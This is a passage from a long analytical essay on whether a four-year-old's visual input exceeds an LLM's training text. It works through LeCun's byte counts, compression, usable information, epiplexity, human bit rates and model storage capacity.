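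At 8.75 bits per fibre and 3 bytes a token, a corpus of about 42 trillion tokens would contain as many bytes as the child receives through the eyes. Qwen3's corpus is already close, at 36 trillion. To match 10<sup>14</sup> bytes, the eyes would have to deliver between 1.3 and 2.1 megabytes a second, depending on where the child's sleep falls between the outer limits for children.

If we count bytes at the cones, the child would receive far more data than any current text corpus contains, because 1.7 megabytes a second is less than half a percent of the capacity of the cones in two eyes.

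The method also works without any neuroscience. The blog post *On the efficiency of human intelligence* (2023) compared a three-year-old with Meta's Llama 65B, which was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. At 16 bits a token, its corpus comes to 22.4 trillion bits. The post assumed that a child has one new experience every second for 12 hours a day, or about 47 million in three years. To match the corpus, each experience would have to contain about 474,000 bits, or 59 kilobytes, roughly the size of a small compressed photograph.

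### From bytes to knowledge of the world

In Zurich, LeCun concluded directly from the two equal totals that training only on text will never produce human-like intelligence. In the 2024 Lex Fridman Podcast interview, he argued that most human knowledge comes from observing and interacting with the world, not from language. He also said that a system probably can't learn a good world model by predicting words, because language contains too little information. Brown University quotes him explaining that a world model predicts what the world will be like after a given action.

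The arithmetic shows that sight gives a young child roughly as many bytes as an LLM gets from its text, but it doesn't show that sight supplies something intelligence needs and text lacks. LeCun drew much the same conclusion when the child's lead was 50-fold and when it had almost disappeared, so his conclusion can't depend much on the size of the lead.

In the later talks, LeCun emphasizes time more. A child's eyes take in about as many bytes in four years as a person could read in 400,000 years. This shows that people take in data slowly when they read, but human reading speed doesn't limit what an LLM can learn from text.

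LeCun has better evidence that doesn't involve bytes. He told the Zurich audience that if a toy car is pushed off a platform and seems to float, a six-month-old barely pays attention, while a ten-month-old looks very surprised. Infants seem to learn about gravity between those ages, before they can talk. This is good evidence that people can learn some physics without language. It doesn't show that a machine couldn't learn the same physics from text, which contains many descriptions of things falling.

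Another of LeCun's examples suggests that the amount of visual data isn't the main difference between people and machines. Self-driving car companies have millions of hours of training data, he pointed out, but can't train a machine to drive as reliably as a person by having it imitate people, while a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Even one million hours is more than 60 times the reference child's waking life. LeCun takes this as a sign that machines need a different way of learning. If he is right, giving current systems as many bytes of video as a child receives wouldn't be enough.

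The AI researcher Steven Byrnes raised two further objections in the discussion of *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*. One is that a comparison between sighted people and leading AI models should include the images those models train on. The 1.689 billion pictures in DINOv3's main dataset, for example, would be about 3.3 × 10<sup>14</sup> bytes at 256 by 256 pixels and 3 bytes a pixel, nearly three times LeCun's current total for the child. But pixels are more like the signal at the cones than the one in the optic nerve, and the child's total at the cones is about 70 times the dataset's.

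Byrnes's other objection is that people born blind, and people who are both deaf and blind, are about as intelligent and capable as anyone else, except where the missing sense is directly relevant. A blind child receives almost none of the data in LeCun's calculation. Each ear has about 30,000 nerve fibres, so at 1 byte a second per fibre, hearing would give her about 3.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> bytes by age four, about 1/26 of the amount in the LLM's text.

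Touch and movement would add to a blind child's total bytes, and LeCun could say that they give her the contact with the world that an LLM lacks. He told Fridman that intelligence needs grounding in some reality, which could be a simulated one. Blind children's development is compatible with that view, but it is strong evidence that a child doesn't need anything like 10<sup>14</sup> bytes from her eyes to develop human intelligence.

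## How much of the raw stream can be learned from

Many of LeCun's critics accept his arithmetic but doubt that a child can use most of the bytes he counts. Gwern Branwen, in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), calls the raw bitrate of the senses "meaningless", because most sensory input is as predictable as what someone sees while sitting in a room looking at a screen. *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun* checks LeCun's 2024 figures and adds that the actual information content is probably orders of magnitude lower.

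Text contains waste too, however, so a fair comparison has to discount both learners' data in the same way.

### Repetition, noise and human summaries

Much of what reaches the eye repeats what is next to it or what came just before. Neighbouring points on a white wall have almost the same colour, and the wall looks the same a second later. Conklin's *I am, myself, a lossy compression* gives the example of a phone photo that would take up about 25 megabytes if the phone stored every pixel separately. As a JPEG it takes up about 3, and few people could see the difference. Video shrinks further, because each frame closely resembles the last.

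A child learns almost nothing from some other details, even though they don't repeat. The exact position of every fibre in a carpet is new information in the technical sense, but it doesn't help predict anything else. *A life is worth 10^x tokens* reports a related intuition from the AI researcher François Chollet that doubling the eye's resolution would double the raw bits without doubling the useful information.

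Text has a further advantage because a person has already chosen what to put in it. Lex Fridman suggested on his podcast that language might therefore contain enough knowledge for a model to work out how the physical world behaves. The sentence "The cup fell off the table and broke." takes up 37 bytes. A child who watches this happen for two seconds receives about 4 million bytes through her optic nerves, at the rate LeCun currently uses.

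The sentence leaves out how fast the cup fell and where the pieces went. A reader can fill in much of this from experience, but LeCun told Fridman that LLMs lack the experience people take for granted when they talk to each other. Yang, Walker and colleagues (2024) likewise argue in *Position* that video captures important physical information that is hard to put into words. According to The Decoder, researchers at Meta and New York University call text a lossy compression of reality, meaning it discards details that nobody can recover from it.

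Both sides therefore agree that text is compressed, but disagree about whether the information it leaves out matters. That depends on the task, since someone learning to catch a cup needs much more of that information than someone who only wants to know whether the cup broke.

### Compressing both sides

Chollet has estimated that the visual system actually takes in less than 1 megabyte of information a second. Over the reference child's 57.6 million waking seconds, that comes to at most 5.8 × 10<sup>13</sup> bytes, or about half of LeCun's current total. By this estimate, the child would have received less data than 10<sup>14</sup> bytes of text.

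But that compares a compressed figure for sight with an uncompressed one for text. A compressor saves space by giving shorter codes to likelier continuations. With the best possible code, a word that has a 50% chance of coming next takes 1 bit, and one with a 1-in-1,024 chance takes 10. The word "time" takes almost no bits after "once upon a".

In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess the next letter of a text, and estimated from their guesses that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. At 1 bit per character, the calculation for a large corpus is:

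1. 10<sup>14</sup> characters at 1 byte each = 10<sup>14</sup> bytes before compression
2. 10<sup>14</sup> characters × 1 bit = 10<sup>14</sup> bits, or 1.25 × 10<sup>13</sup> bytes after compression
3. 1.25 × 10<sup>13</sup> bytes ÷ 57.6 million seconds = 217,000 bytes, or about 1.7 million bits, a second

The child has received as much data as the LLM if what she sees still takes up 1.7 million bits a second after compression. Streaming services typically use a similar rate for standard-definition video, 1 to 3 million bits a second, and about 5 million for high definition.

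| Rate for the child's sight | Bits a second | Bytes by age four | Multiple of the compressed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-quality video stream | 1 million | 7.2 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 0.6 |
| Break-even | 1.7 million | 1.25 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 1 |
| High-definition stream | 5 million | 3.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 2.9 |
| Chollet's ceiling | 8 million | 5.8 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 4.6 |
| Optic nerves at LeCun's current rate, not compressed further | 16 million | 1.15 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 9.2 |

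By Chollet's figure, the child receives more data than the model once the model's training text is also compressed, unless the true rate is less than about a fifth of his upper limit.

The text may compress further than this. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula fitted to real training runs, in which a perfect language model would still need 1.69 nats (2.4 bits) per token. At 4.5 characters a token, that is 0.54 bits per character, which would nearly halve both the text total and the break-even rate. *On the efficiency of human intelligence* notes more generally that the text models train on can be called redundant just as human experience can.

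These totals also treat the two streams differently. Text compression is normally lossless, so a computer can restore every letter, while streaming video drops detail that viewers are unlikely to notice. Storing the same video without loss would take many times more space, and a lossy version of the text, such as a summary of each page, would take much less. Compression therefore leaves the comparison as close as before, and which learner has more data still depends on the choice of settings.

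### Why compressed size doesn't measure learning

Even perfect lossless compression wouldn't measure how much of the stream can be learned from, because a lossless compressor has to keep the noise. The smallest size it can reach is the stream's entropy, and noise has more entropy than anything else.

Suppose a child watches a screen of static, in which each of 640 by 480 dots randomly turns black or white 30 times a second. Each dot needs one bit per frame, so the screen produces 9.2 million bits a second, and no lossless compressor can reduce that on average. If she watched it during all her waking hours until age four, she would receive 6.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> bytes, over five times as much as the compressed text. All she could learn from it is that each dot is equally likely to be black or white, and she could learn that in a few seconds.

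There is almost nothing to learn from a blank wall either, which has almost no entropy. Useful material, such as speech or a rolling ball, is partly predictable, and we can't tell from its entropy how much of it is pattern and how much is noise. Text also contains noise. Finzi and colleagues give the example of configuration files full of randomly generated access keys, which a model can't predict however long it trains.

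### Information that a given learner can use

How much can be learned from data also depends on the learner. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) opens with the example of intercepting an enemy's coded messages. In standard information theory, the messages contain the enemy's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decode them. But someone without that power learns nothing from them.

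Xu and colleagues therefore define the information in X about Y relative to V, the set of prediction rules that a learner is able to use:

I<sub>V</sub>(X → Y) = H<sub>V</sub>(Y) − H<sub>V</sub>(Y | X)

H<sub>V</sub>(Y) is the learner's average uncertainty about Y, in bits, when it predicts Y without X using its best available rule. H<sub>V</sub>(Y | X) is the same quantity when the learner has X. The difference, called V-information, measures how much X improves the learner's predictions.

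For example, a learner has to say whether a photograph shows a cup or a dog, and the two are equally likely. Without the photograph, the uncertainty is 1 bit. The table assumes that each learner's confidence matches how often it is right.

| Learner | Correct answers | Uncertainty left | Usable information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can't see the photograph | 50% | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Judges only by average brightness | 60% | 0.97 | 0.03 |
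| Small neural network | 90% | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Person | 99.9% | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The photograph might take up 36 million bytes in every row. Encrypting it would leave its size unchanged but reduce its usable information to about zero for all of these learners.

If V contains every possible rule, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information. If V contains only straight-line rules of a certain kind, it reduces to the share of variance explained in regression. V-information also depends on direction, since one thing can be easy to predict from another but not the other way round. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses the same measure to compare neural networks, and notes that data can hold a lot of information about something in a form too tangled for a particular learner to use.

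In standard information theory, processing data can never add information about anything else, but it can add usable information, as decoding a message does. This helps explain why the same head-camera video supported far more word learning when Frank and colleagues processed it with a vision network trained on internet images. It also makes Fridman's objection more precise. An LLM learns from text whose writers have already done much of the processing that turns sights into concepts, while a baby has to do that processing herself.

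V-information can't give a single total for a childhood, because it depends on which target, Y, is being predicted. A morning in the kitchen might contain a lot of usable information about how water pours but none about the past tense.

### Separating structure from noise

Finzi and colleagues wanted a measure that doesn't require choosing a task. Their starting point is an old way of describing data in two parts. One part is a program that captures the patterns, and the other is a code for whatever the program fails to predict. They consider only programs that run within a time limit T, and choose the program P that makes the total as short as possible:

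length of P + average of log<sub>2</sub>(1 / P(X))

P(X) is the probability that the program assigns to the data. The length of the best program, in bits, is the data's epiplexity (short for "epistemic complexity"). The other term is the data's time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to a learner with that much computing power. Static has high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can describe it as uniformly random. A blank wall is low in both. English has high epiplexity, because a program needs to contain grammar and many facts to predict it well.

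An experiment with three simple rules shows how much the time limit matters. Each rule updates a row of 64 cells, each 0 or 1, by setting every cell's new value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. Finzi and colleagues gave models the starting row and trained them to predict the row 48 steps later. Rule 15 makes a regular pattern with little structure to find, and the models learned it quickly. Rule 30 makes a pattern that looks random, and the models never improved. Rule 54 makes shapes that move and collide, and the models kept learning as they got more computing power. All three rules are equally short, and a learner with enough computing power could run them.

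Nobody can search through all possible programs, so the researchers use neural networks and estimate how much they have learned. A network's file size doesn't measure this, because a large network trained on little data leaves most of its capacity unused. A quick method counts how many more bits the network needed for each example during training than it would need at the end, and adds up the differences. If the network needed 10, 7, 5 and 5 bits for four successive examples, and would need 5 for each once trained, it has learned about 5 + 2 = 7 bits.

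A stricter method trains a second network on data generated by the first and adds up the differences between their predictions. It takes 2 to 10 times as long as the quick method. The quick method's estimates are typically several times higher, but the two methods rank datasets similarly.

Finzi and colleagues used the stricter method to compare 5 billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small greyscale images. The text had the most epiplexity, followed by the chess games. The images contained the most information overall but the least structure, and over 99% of their information was random. Even in the text, structure was a tiny fraction of the total information.

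For larger datasets, the researchers used published formulas for how a network's errors fall with more training. These give the amount of structure in D tokens, with unlimited computing power, as:

S = β / (1 − β) × D<sub>0</sub><sup>β</sup> × D<sup>1−β</sup>

The constant β measures how quickly the errors fall as data grows, and D<sub>0</sub> sets the scale. β is 0.285 for text and 0.718 for video, while D<sub>0</sub> is 1.49 billion tokens for text and 179 million for video. The formula gives nats, and dividing by 0.693 converts them to bits. The table shows the formula's results for a trillion tokens of each kind of data.

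| Data | Structure (bits) | Unpredictable remainder (bits) | Structure as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 90 billion | 2.7 trillion | 3% |
| Images, as a 32 × 32 grid of image tokens | 14 billion | 4.8 trillion | 0.3% |
| Video, as image tokens | 7.5 billion | 1.7 trillion | 0.4% |
| Images, as 32 × 32 raw pixels | 5 billion | 3.3 trillion | 0.2% |

A very rough estimate for the child and the LLM follows from the same formula:

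1. A corpus of 30 trillion text tokens contains about 1 trillion bits of structure, or 128 billion bytes.
2. Gemini's settings turned the child's four years of sight into between 2 billion and 3.9 trillion tokens. As video, those contain between 1.3 billion and 11 billion bits of structure.
3. The text therefore contains roughly 90 to 800 times as much.

The LLM is well ahead of the child by this measure. The result is also much less sensitive to settings than a token count. Across the settings, the child's token count varies 2,000-fold, while the amount of structure varies less than ninefold.

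The estimate has serious problems, though. The formula was fitted to different tokens from Gemini's, using clips of only 16 × 16 × 16 tokens. Models can't learn from such small clips what happens over several minutes or what small details look like. Internet clips are also more varied than one child's home, which would make the child's true figure lower. Above all, the formula describes a network that tries to predict every token of a video, and a child almost certainly learns in some other way.

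There is some evidence that epiplexity tracks useful learning. A model trained on chess games with the final board shown before the moves learned more structure than one trained on the same games in the usual order, and was later better at judging which side was winning. But Finzi and colleagues stress that more structure doesn't guarantee better performance on a given task. For example, the facts about tax law in a web corpus count as structure, but learning them doesn't help with catching a ball.

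### LeCun's defence of redundancy

In a note reproduced by Le, LeCun concedes that video is more redundant than text but says that self-supervised learning needs redundancy. A self-supervised network learns without labels, by predicting one part of its data from another. If the parts were unrelated, as in static, the network could not predict one from the other.

The neuroscientist Horace Barlow proposed in 1961 that the senses work by recoding highly redundant input into a form whose parts are independent. *Barlow Twins* (2021), a paper LeCun co-wrote, turned this idea into a training method. A network receives two altered copies of the same picture and learns to produce matching descriptions of them, while keeping the parts of each description from duplicating one another.

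LeCun is right that a stream without redundancy would be useless, which is a good reply to anyone who treats the compressed size as the amount a child can learn. But it doesn't justify counting every repeated byte in full. A baby needs to see many things fall before she expects the next one to fall, and after that, another falling spoon teaches her much less.

The returns from more video might diminish quickly. Under the video formula, ten times as much video would contain only 1.9 times as much structure, compared with 5.2 times for text. Repetition in a child's life could still be more valuable than the formula implies, for example if it helps her remember.

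### What abstract prediction concedes

LeCun told Fridman that he and his colleagues at Meta had spent about ten years trying to train networks to predict video directly. If a camera pans around a room, a network might predict another wall, but it can't predict details such as the painting on the wall or the texture of the carpet. LeCun called the attempts a complete failure for learning good representations, even though the same approach works well for text.

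His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). One network turns a complete image or video into a list of numbers, called a representation, and another does the same for a damaged copy. A third network predicts the complete version's representation from the damaged copy's, so none of the networks has to reproduce the carpet. The main danger is that the networks learn to give every input the same representation. Prediction would then be perfect, but the representations would contain no information about the input.

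LeCun and Manyika discuss the same idea in physics in their 2026 conversation. The ideal gas law relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature while ignoring the position and speed of nearly every molecule. LeCun considers this ability to keep what helps prediction and drop the rest the root of science, and arguably of intelligence.

This account of learning is persuasive, but if a good learner throws away most of what reaches it, 10<sup>14</sup> bytes is only an upper limit on what a child could learn from. LeCun would need to estimate how much remains. At his current rate for the optic nerve, the child's representation is larger than the losslessly compressed text only if it keeps more than about a ninth of the signal. The gas example suggests the true share could be far smaller.

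Text would need the same treatment, since "the big dog" and "the large dog" mean nearly the same thing and a learner could drop the difference. LeCun says that predicting every detail is less of a problem in language, because a model can assign a probability to each word in a finite dictionary. That makes text easier to train on, but not every detail in it is worth learning. We can't use abstract prediction to determine which learner has had more data until someone measures how much of the human and machine data remains after such details are dropped.

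This does not refute LeCun's broader case, however. A few useful facts about how objects move might take up very little space and still be missing from text, or be much harder to learn from it. Whether that is so depends on what models can learn from video.

### What models have learned from video alone

The most direct evidence comes from tests of intuitive physics, which borrow a method from infant research. Researchers show a model two similar videos, one showing something impossible, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and vanishes. The model predicts what will come next, and researchers treat its error as a measure of surprise. The model passes if its error is larger for the impossible video.

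In 2025, Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta tested V-JEPA, a network trained without text to predict abstract representations of ordinary videos. It scored 98% on one such test, IntPhys, where guessing would score 50%. Networks that predicted pixels, and multimodal models that reasoned in text, scored close to chance. This supports LeCun's view that the type of prediction matters, and shows that a network can learn from video alone that objects persist.

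The same study found that a version trained on about a week of unique video, equal to about 1% of the reference child's waking hours, still scored above chance. A network can therefore begin to learn basic physical expectations from a tiny fraction of the data that LeCun counts.

Models did worse on a harder test, IntPhys 2, which a Meta team that included Garrido released later in 2025. Its scenes are more complicated and realistic, and most models did little better than chance, while people were almost always right. In 2026, LeCun said the video models at his company, AMI Labs, can already detect impossible events, according to The Next Web, which gives no test scores.

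Video can also teach a model things that help it act. Meta trained V-JEPA 2 (2025) on more than a million hours of internet video, then gave it fewer than 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then plan how a robot arm should pick up and move objects in laboratories it had never seen. It learned this without text, but the video lasted over 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake.

Systems that generate pixels have also improved since LeCun called that approach a failure. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that the video generator Veo 3 could outline objects, solve simple mazes and do many other visual tasks that nobody had specifically trained it for. Veo learned from videos paired with written descriptions, so its success doesn't show how much it could have learned from the videos alone.

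## Counting what the learner retains

Researchers can also compare two learners by their retained information, which is the number of bits each has stored, rather than by how much data reached them. Some then use estimates of retained information to work out how much must have gone in. The results are far smaller than the 10<sup>14</sup> bytes in LeCun's comparison. By one estimate, everything a person could learn in a hundred years would fit on a cheap memory stick.

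### Ten bits a second

That estimate comes from Zheng and Meister and rests on their figure of about 10 bits a second for human behaviour.

Behaviour has no natural size in bits. If someone scratches a toe, recording the movement in microns instead of centimetres gives more bits. Zheng and Meister avoid this problem by choosing tasks with a clear result and counting only the differences that affect it. For a typist copying a manuscript, they count which key is hit and ignore whether the keystroke took 91 or 92 milliseconds.

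A very fast typist manages 120 words a minute. English text carries about 1 bit per character, so:

1. 2 words a second × 5 characters = 10 characters a second
2. 10 characters × 1 bit = 10 bits a second

Typists depend on English being this predictable, and slow down sharply when they have to copy random letters.

In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister argues that slow fingers don't explain the low rate, because perception alone is about as slow. The evidence includes blindfold cubing, in which a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. In a record solve in 2023, Tommy Cherry studied the cube for 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits a second.

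Memorising a shuffled deck of cards tests perception over a longer delay. A deck has about 2<sup>226</sup> possible orders, so its order carries about 226 bits. The 2018 record holder studied the deck for 12.74 seconds, a rate of 17.7 bits a second. Recall did not begin until five minutes after the deck first appeared.

| Task | Basis of the estimate | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits in five minutes | 4.9 |
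| Pressing the key for whichever lamp lights up | 2 to 10 equally likely lamps | about 5 |
| Tetris | 36 possible placements, 3 or 4 pieces a second | about 7 |
| Typing | 10 characters a second | 10 |
| Blindfold cubing | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | 160 words a minute | about 13 |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Reading | 7 to 9 letters per fixation | 28–45 |
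| Speaking | Recordings in 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising drawings | Two of 1,000 common objects in half a second | 30–50 |

The Tetris figure of 7 bits a second looks like a mistake. Choosing among 36 placements takes 5.2 bits, so 3.5 pieces a second would give about 18 bits a second.

The highest rates are less impressive than they look. The speech figure counts the information in the sounds, and *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025) cites an estimate of only about 13 bits a second for the words. At a typical 250 words a minute, a reader covers about 21 letters a second, fewer than the number used in the table. The test with drawings lasted half a second, and nobody has shown that people can keep up that rate. For sustained, deliberate tasks, 10 bits a second seems right to within a factor of two or three.

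### A lifetime in four gigabytes

Someone who took in 10 bits every second, without sleeping, for 100 years would acquire about 3.2 × 10<sup>10</sup> bits, or just under 4 gigabytes. Zheng and Meister describe this as learning at a card champion's pace, although the champion's own 17.7 bits a second would give about 7 gigabytes. For the reference child, counting waking time only:

1. 57.6 million seconds × 10 bits = 576 million bits
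2. 576 million bits ÷ 8 = 72 million bytes, or 72 megabytes

The full range in the table, from about 5 to 50 bits a second, gives 36 to 360 megabytes. Even 360 megabytes is more than 300,000 times smaller than LeCun's current total for the child's eyes.

72 megabytes is a generous limit on what she could deliberately memorise. These rates come from adults, several of them champions making their greatest effort, and a child soon forgets most of what she notices.

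The brain appears to have room for far more. Zheng and Meister multiply 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, the connections between brain cells, by 5 bits each and get roughly 50 terabytes, over 10,000 times their lifetime total. Researchers still dispute whether synapses hold all of a person's memories. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons, and cell fate* (Cook, 2026) lists evidence against this, including fruit-fly larvae that learned to avoid an odour and still avoided it after metamorphosis, even though the relevant synapses had broken apart.

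### The kitten raised among stripes

People also learn a great deal without trying. A child's visual system develops as she looks around, and she could not report most of what it has learned. If this kind of learning stores many bits, a limit based on deliberate tasks will not include them.

Zheng and Meister reply with a well-known experiment on kittens. Researchers raised them in surroundings painted with vertical black and white stripes. Allowing for movements of the head, a kitten saw edges within about 20 degrees of vertical, a range of 40 degrees instead of the usual 180. This changed the wiring of its visual cortex. Zheng and Meister suppose that the kitten learned the new range perfectly, and calculate what it gained:

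log<sub>2</sub>(180 ÷ 40) = about 2 bits

They say the same holds for other visual statistics, such as the mix of colours or of coarse and fine detail. These vary little across the visual field, so the brain can learn them once and apply them everywhere. On this view, a lifetime of looking adds only a few bits per feature.

The formula gives the number of bits the kitten saves each time it predicts the angle of an edge, which isn't quite the amount it stored. Recording the range itself, with its centre and width each to the nearest degree, would take about 15 bits. That is still very little, so the choice of example is the more serious problem.

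The distribution of edge angles is about the simplest thing to learn from a scene. To recognise a cup, a child also has to learn which edges, curves, colours and shadows occur together, and how they change as the cup turns. Six features with ten possible values each have a million combinations, and the common ones can't be identified from each feature's distribution alone. Learning something once and applying it across the visual field saves a lot of storage, but the child still has to learn which combinations make up a cup.

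Artificial networks suggest that this takes far more than a few bits. AlexNet, a convolutional network that Zheng and Meister discuss, has about 60 million parameters, even though they mention such networks elsewhere as an example of how little a visual system needs to learn. Convolutional networks apply the same feature detectors all over an image, but most of AlexNet's parameters are in its last layers, which don't share detectors this way. The video formula of Finzi and colleagues gave 1.3 billion to 11 billion bits of learnable structure for the child's four years of sight, or 2 to 19 times the 576 million bits above.

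Neither comparison measures a brain, and a network may store far more than it needs. But the few bits counted for the kitten can't represent everything it learns in learning to see, so 72 megabytes is not a limit on everything the child has learned.

### Balance and movement

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, raised a different objection in The New York Times (2024). He said Zheng and Meister had left out the unconscious signals that people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip, and that including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate". He found their argument nearly airtight for conscious tasks and memories.

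Sauerbrei and Pruszynski objected to the figure of 10 bits per second in *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (*Nature Neuroscience*, 2025). *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) summarises their argument as being that the unconscious control of movement engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of a person's information. Xie and Alanwar therefore apply the figure only to language, reading and deliberate choice.

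Zheng and Meister did include some movement. In laboratory tests from the 1950s, people moved their forearms back and forth between targets as fast as they could, and reached 10 to 12 bits a second. Those tests scored only whether the arm arrived at the target, not the adjustments in the back and legs that kept the person upright. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) describes the measure as the rate at which someone determines the outcome of a given task, using a natural body and a fixed way of responding.

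This leaves a large gap in the count for a young child. Between her first and fourth birthdays she learns to walk, run, climb stairs and catch herself when she stumbles. She must have stored something to do this, and nobody seems to have estimated how many bits it takes.

### What people remember

In 1986, the psychologist Thomas Landauer tried to estimate how much information people hold in memory. *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) describes one of his methods, which used tests of whether people could recognise pictures they had seen before. Landauer modelled the brain as storing each picture as a random string of bits, and calculated how long the strings would have to be to explain people's scores.

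For example, suppose someone studies 1,000 pictures and then has to pick the familiar one from each of a series of pairs. If they store each picture as a 12-bit code, there are 4,096 possible codes, and a new picture would match a stored code by accident about 22% of the time. They would then have to guess between the two pictures, so they would choose wrongly in about 11% of pairs. A score of 89% therefore implies that they retained about 12 bits per picture.

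Landauer's results ranged from 10 to 14 bits a picture. Later researchers got 13.8 for adults and 10.4 for children aged four and six. Landauer also estimated how many words Stanford students knew, counting 30 to 50 bits for each word. The methods all gave totals of around a billion bits, or 125 megabytes.

Such figures depend on the test. Someone who can say which way a cup was facing must have stored more about it than someone who can only say they have seen it before. Lawrence Hunter criticised Landauer's estimate in 1988. In the title of his published reply, Landauer called it an estimate of how much people remember, not of their underlying cognitive capacities. The brain might use thousands of bits to hold a memory that counts as 12 bits on a recognition test.

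### What a language takes

Mollica and Piantadosi asked the narrower question of how much information someone must store to know English. For each part of the language, they compared a learner's uncertainty before and after learning it. They aimed only for the right order of magnitude.

| Part of English | Basis of the best guess | Bits | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 50 sounds × 15 bits | 750 | 375–1,500 |
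| Word forms | 40,000 words and idioms × 10 bits | 400,000 | 200,000–640,000 |
| Meanings | 40,000 × 300 bits | 12 million | 554,000–40 million |
| How common each word is | 40,000 × 2 bits | 80,000 | 40,000–120,000 |
| Grammar | Structures of 111 sentences | 697 | 134–1,394 |
| Total | | 12.5 million, or 1.56 megabytes | 0.8–41 million |

The figure for word forms measures the information in each word's sequence of sounds. It is only 10 bits a word because some sequences are much more likely than others in English.

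Mollica and Piantadosi represent word meanings in a 300-dimensional space where similar words lie close together. Learning "accordion" narrows its possible meanings to a small region of that space, which they estimate takes about 1 bit of information per dimension. Their lowest estimate assumes that a child is born with all 40,000 concepts and only has to match them to the right words.

For grammar, they counted the ways of grouping the words in a sentence. Three words have two possible groupings, so knowing the right one takes 1 bit. Eleven words have 16,796, so it takes about 14 bits. They added up the bits for 111 textbook sentences meant to cover the main constructions of English.

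The meanings make up 96% of the total, so the result depends almost entirely on the least certain estimate. The formula for meanings also appears to leave out a square, which halves the answer. Correcting it would raise the best guess for English to about 3 megabytes. The list omits intonation, accents, common word sequences and knowledge of how people use language in conversation. It also includes only enough information about an accordion to distinguish it from similar things, not what a musician knows about playing one.

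The dispute over inborn knowledge of language has centred on grammar, but Mollica and Piantadosi estimate that all of English grammar takes about as many bits as two or three word meanings. They suggest that any inborn knowledge specific to language is more likely to help with meanings than with grammar.

Their figures are for adults. If the reference child knows 5,000 words, the same assumptions give her about 1.6 million bits, or 0.2 megabytes.

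### Storage in a model's parameters

Researchers can measure a model's storage more directly, because they control everything it trains on. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2-style models on sequences of 64 tokens, each token drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so each sequence carries 704 bits. Nothing in one sequence helps predict another, so a model can do better than chance only by memorising.

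The probabilities that a trained model assigns to a sequence determine how many bits are needed to encode the sequence using the model. If a sequence takes 704 bits to encode without the model and 500 with it, the model has stored 204 bits about the sequence. Morris and colleagues added up these savings over each dataset, using increasingly large datasets. The total rose until the model was full, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

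Each of those parameters took up 16 bits of memory. Using 32 bits instead raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of a model's file size is not usable storage.

Other methods give lower figures. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented facts and found that they stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times, and 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. Reducing each parameter to 8 bits after training did not lower this capacity, but reducing it to 4 bits cut the capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) found that small models compressed this much can still write rare words that they can no longer define.

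The storage figure also varies with the task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied Morris and colleagues' approach to random labels and got only about 0.8 bits per parameter. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) found that, over the range it tested, the width a model needs to memorise a dataset perfectly grows only with the logarithm of the dataset's size. The number of bits per parameter may therefore vary with model size.

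Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. At their rate, its capacity would be:

1. 8 billion parameters × 3.6 bits = 28.8 billion bits
2. 28.8 billion bits ÷ 8 = 3.6 billion bytes, or 3.6 gigabytes

A model with 8 billion parameters would have room for 2 gigabytes at 2 bits per parameter, or 3.6 gigabytes at 3.6 bits. That is 28 to 50 times the child's 72 megabytes. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested open models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. At the same rates, the largest would have room for 400 to 720 gigabytes.

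These totals are a large extrapolation, because Morris and colleagues measured capacity in models with at most 20 million parameters. They also describe how much a model can store, whereas the child's 72 megabytes is a limit on how much she could take in. Her storage capacity is far larger, since her synapses could hold 50 terabytes, about 14,000 times the smaller model's 3.6 gigabytes.

Capacity on random sequences also doesn't measure what a model has learned from real text. When Morris and colleagues trained models on web pages instead, the models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. With still more text, the models retained less about each passage and got better at predicting passages they had never seen.

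### Why storage can't size the input

Retained information is a good unit for questions about storage. Li uses it to estimate the size of models with undisclosed parameter counts, by testing how many obscure facts the models know. A founding year that could be any of about 500 takes 9 bits to store, and a model can't work it out by reasoning better. Across 93 open models, the share of facts recalled rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count. The size estimates could be off by a factor of about three in either direction.

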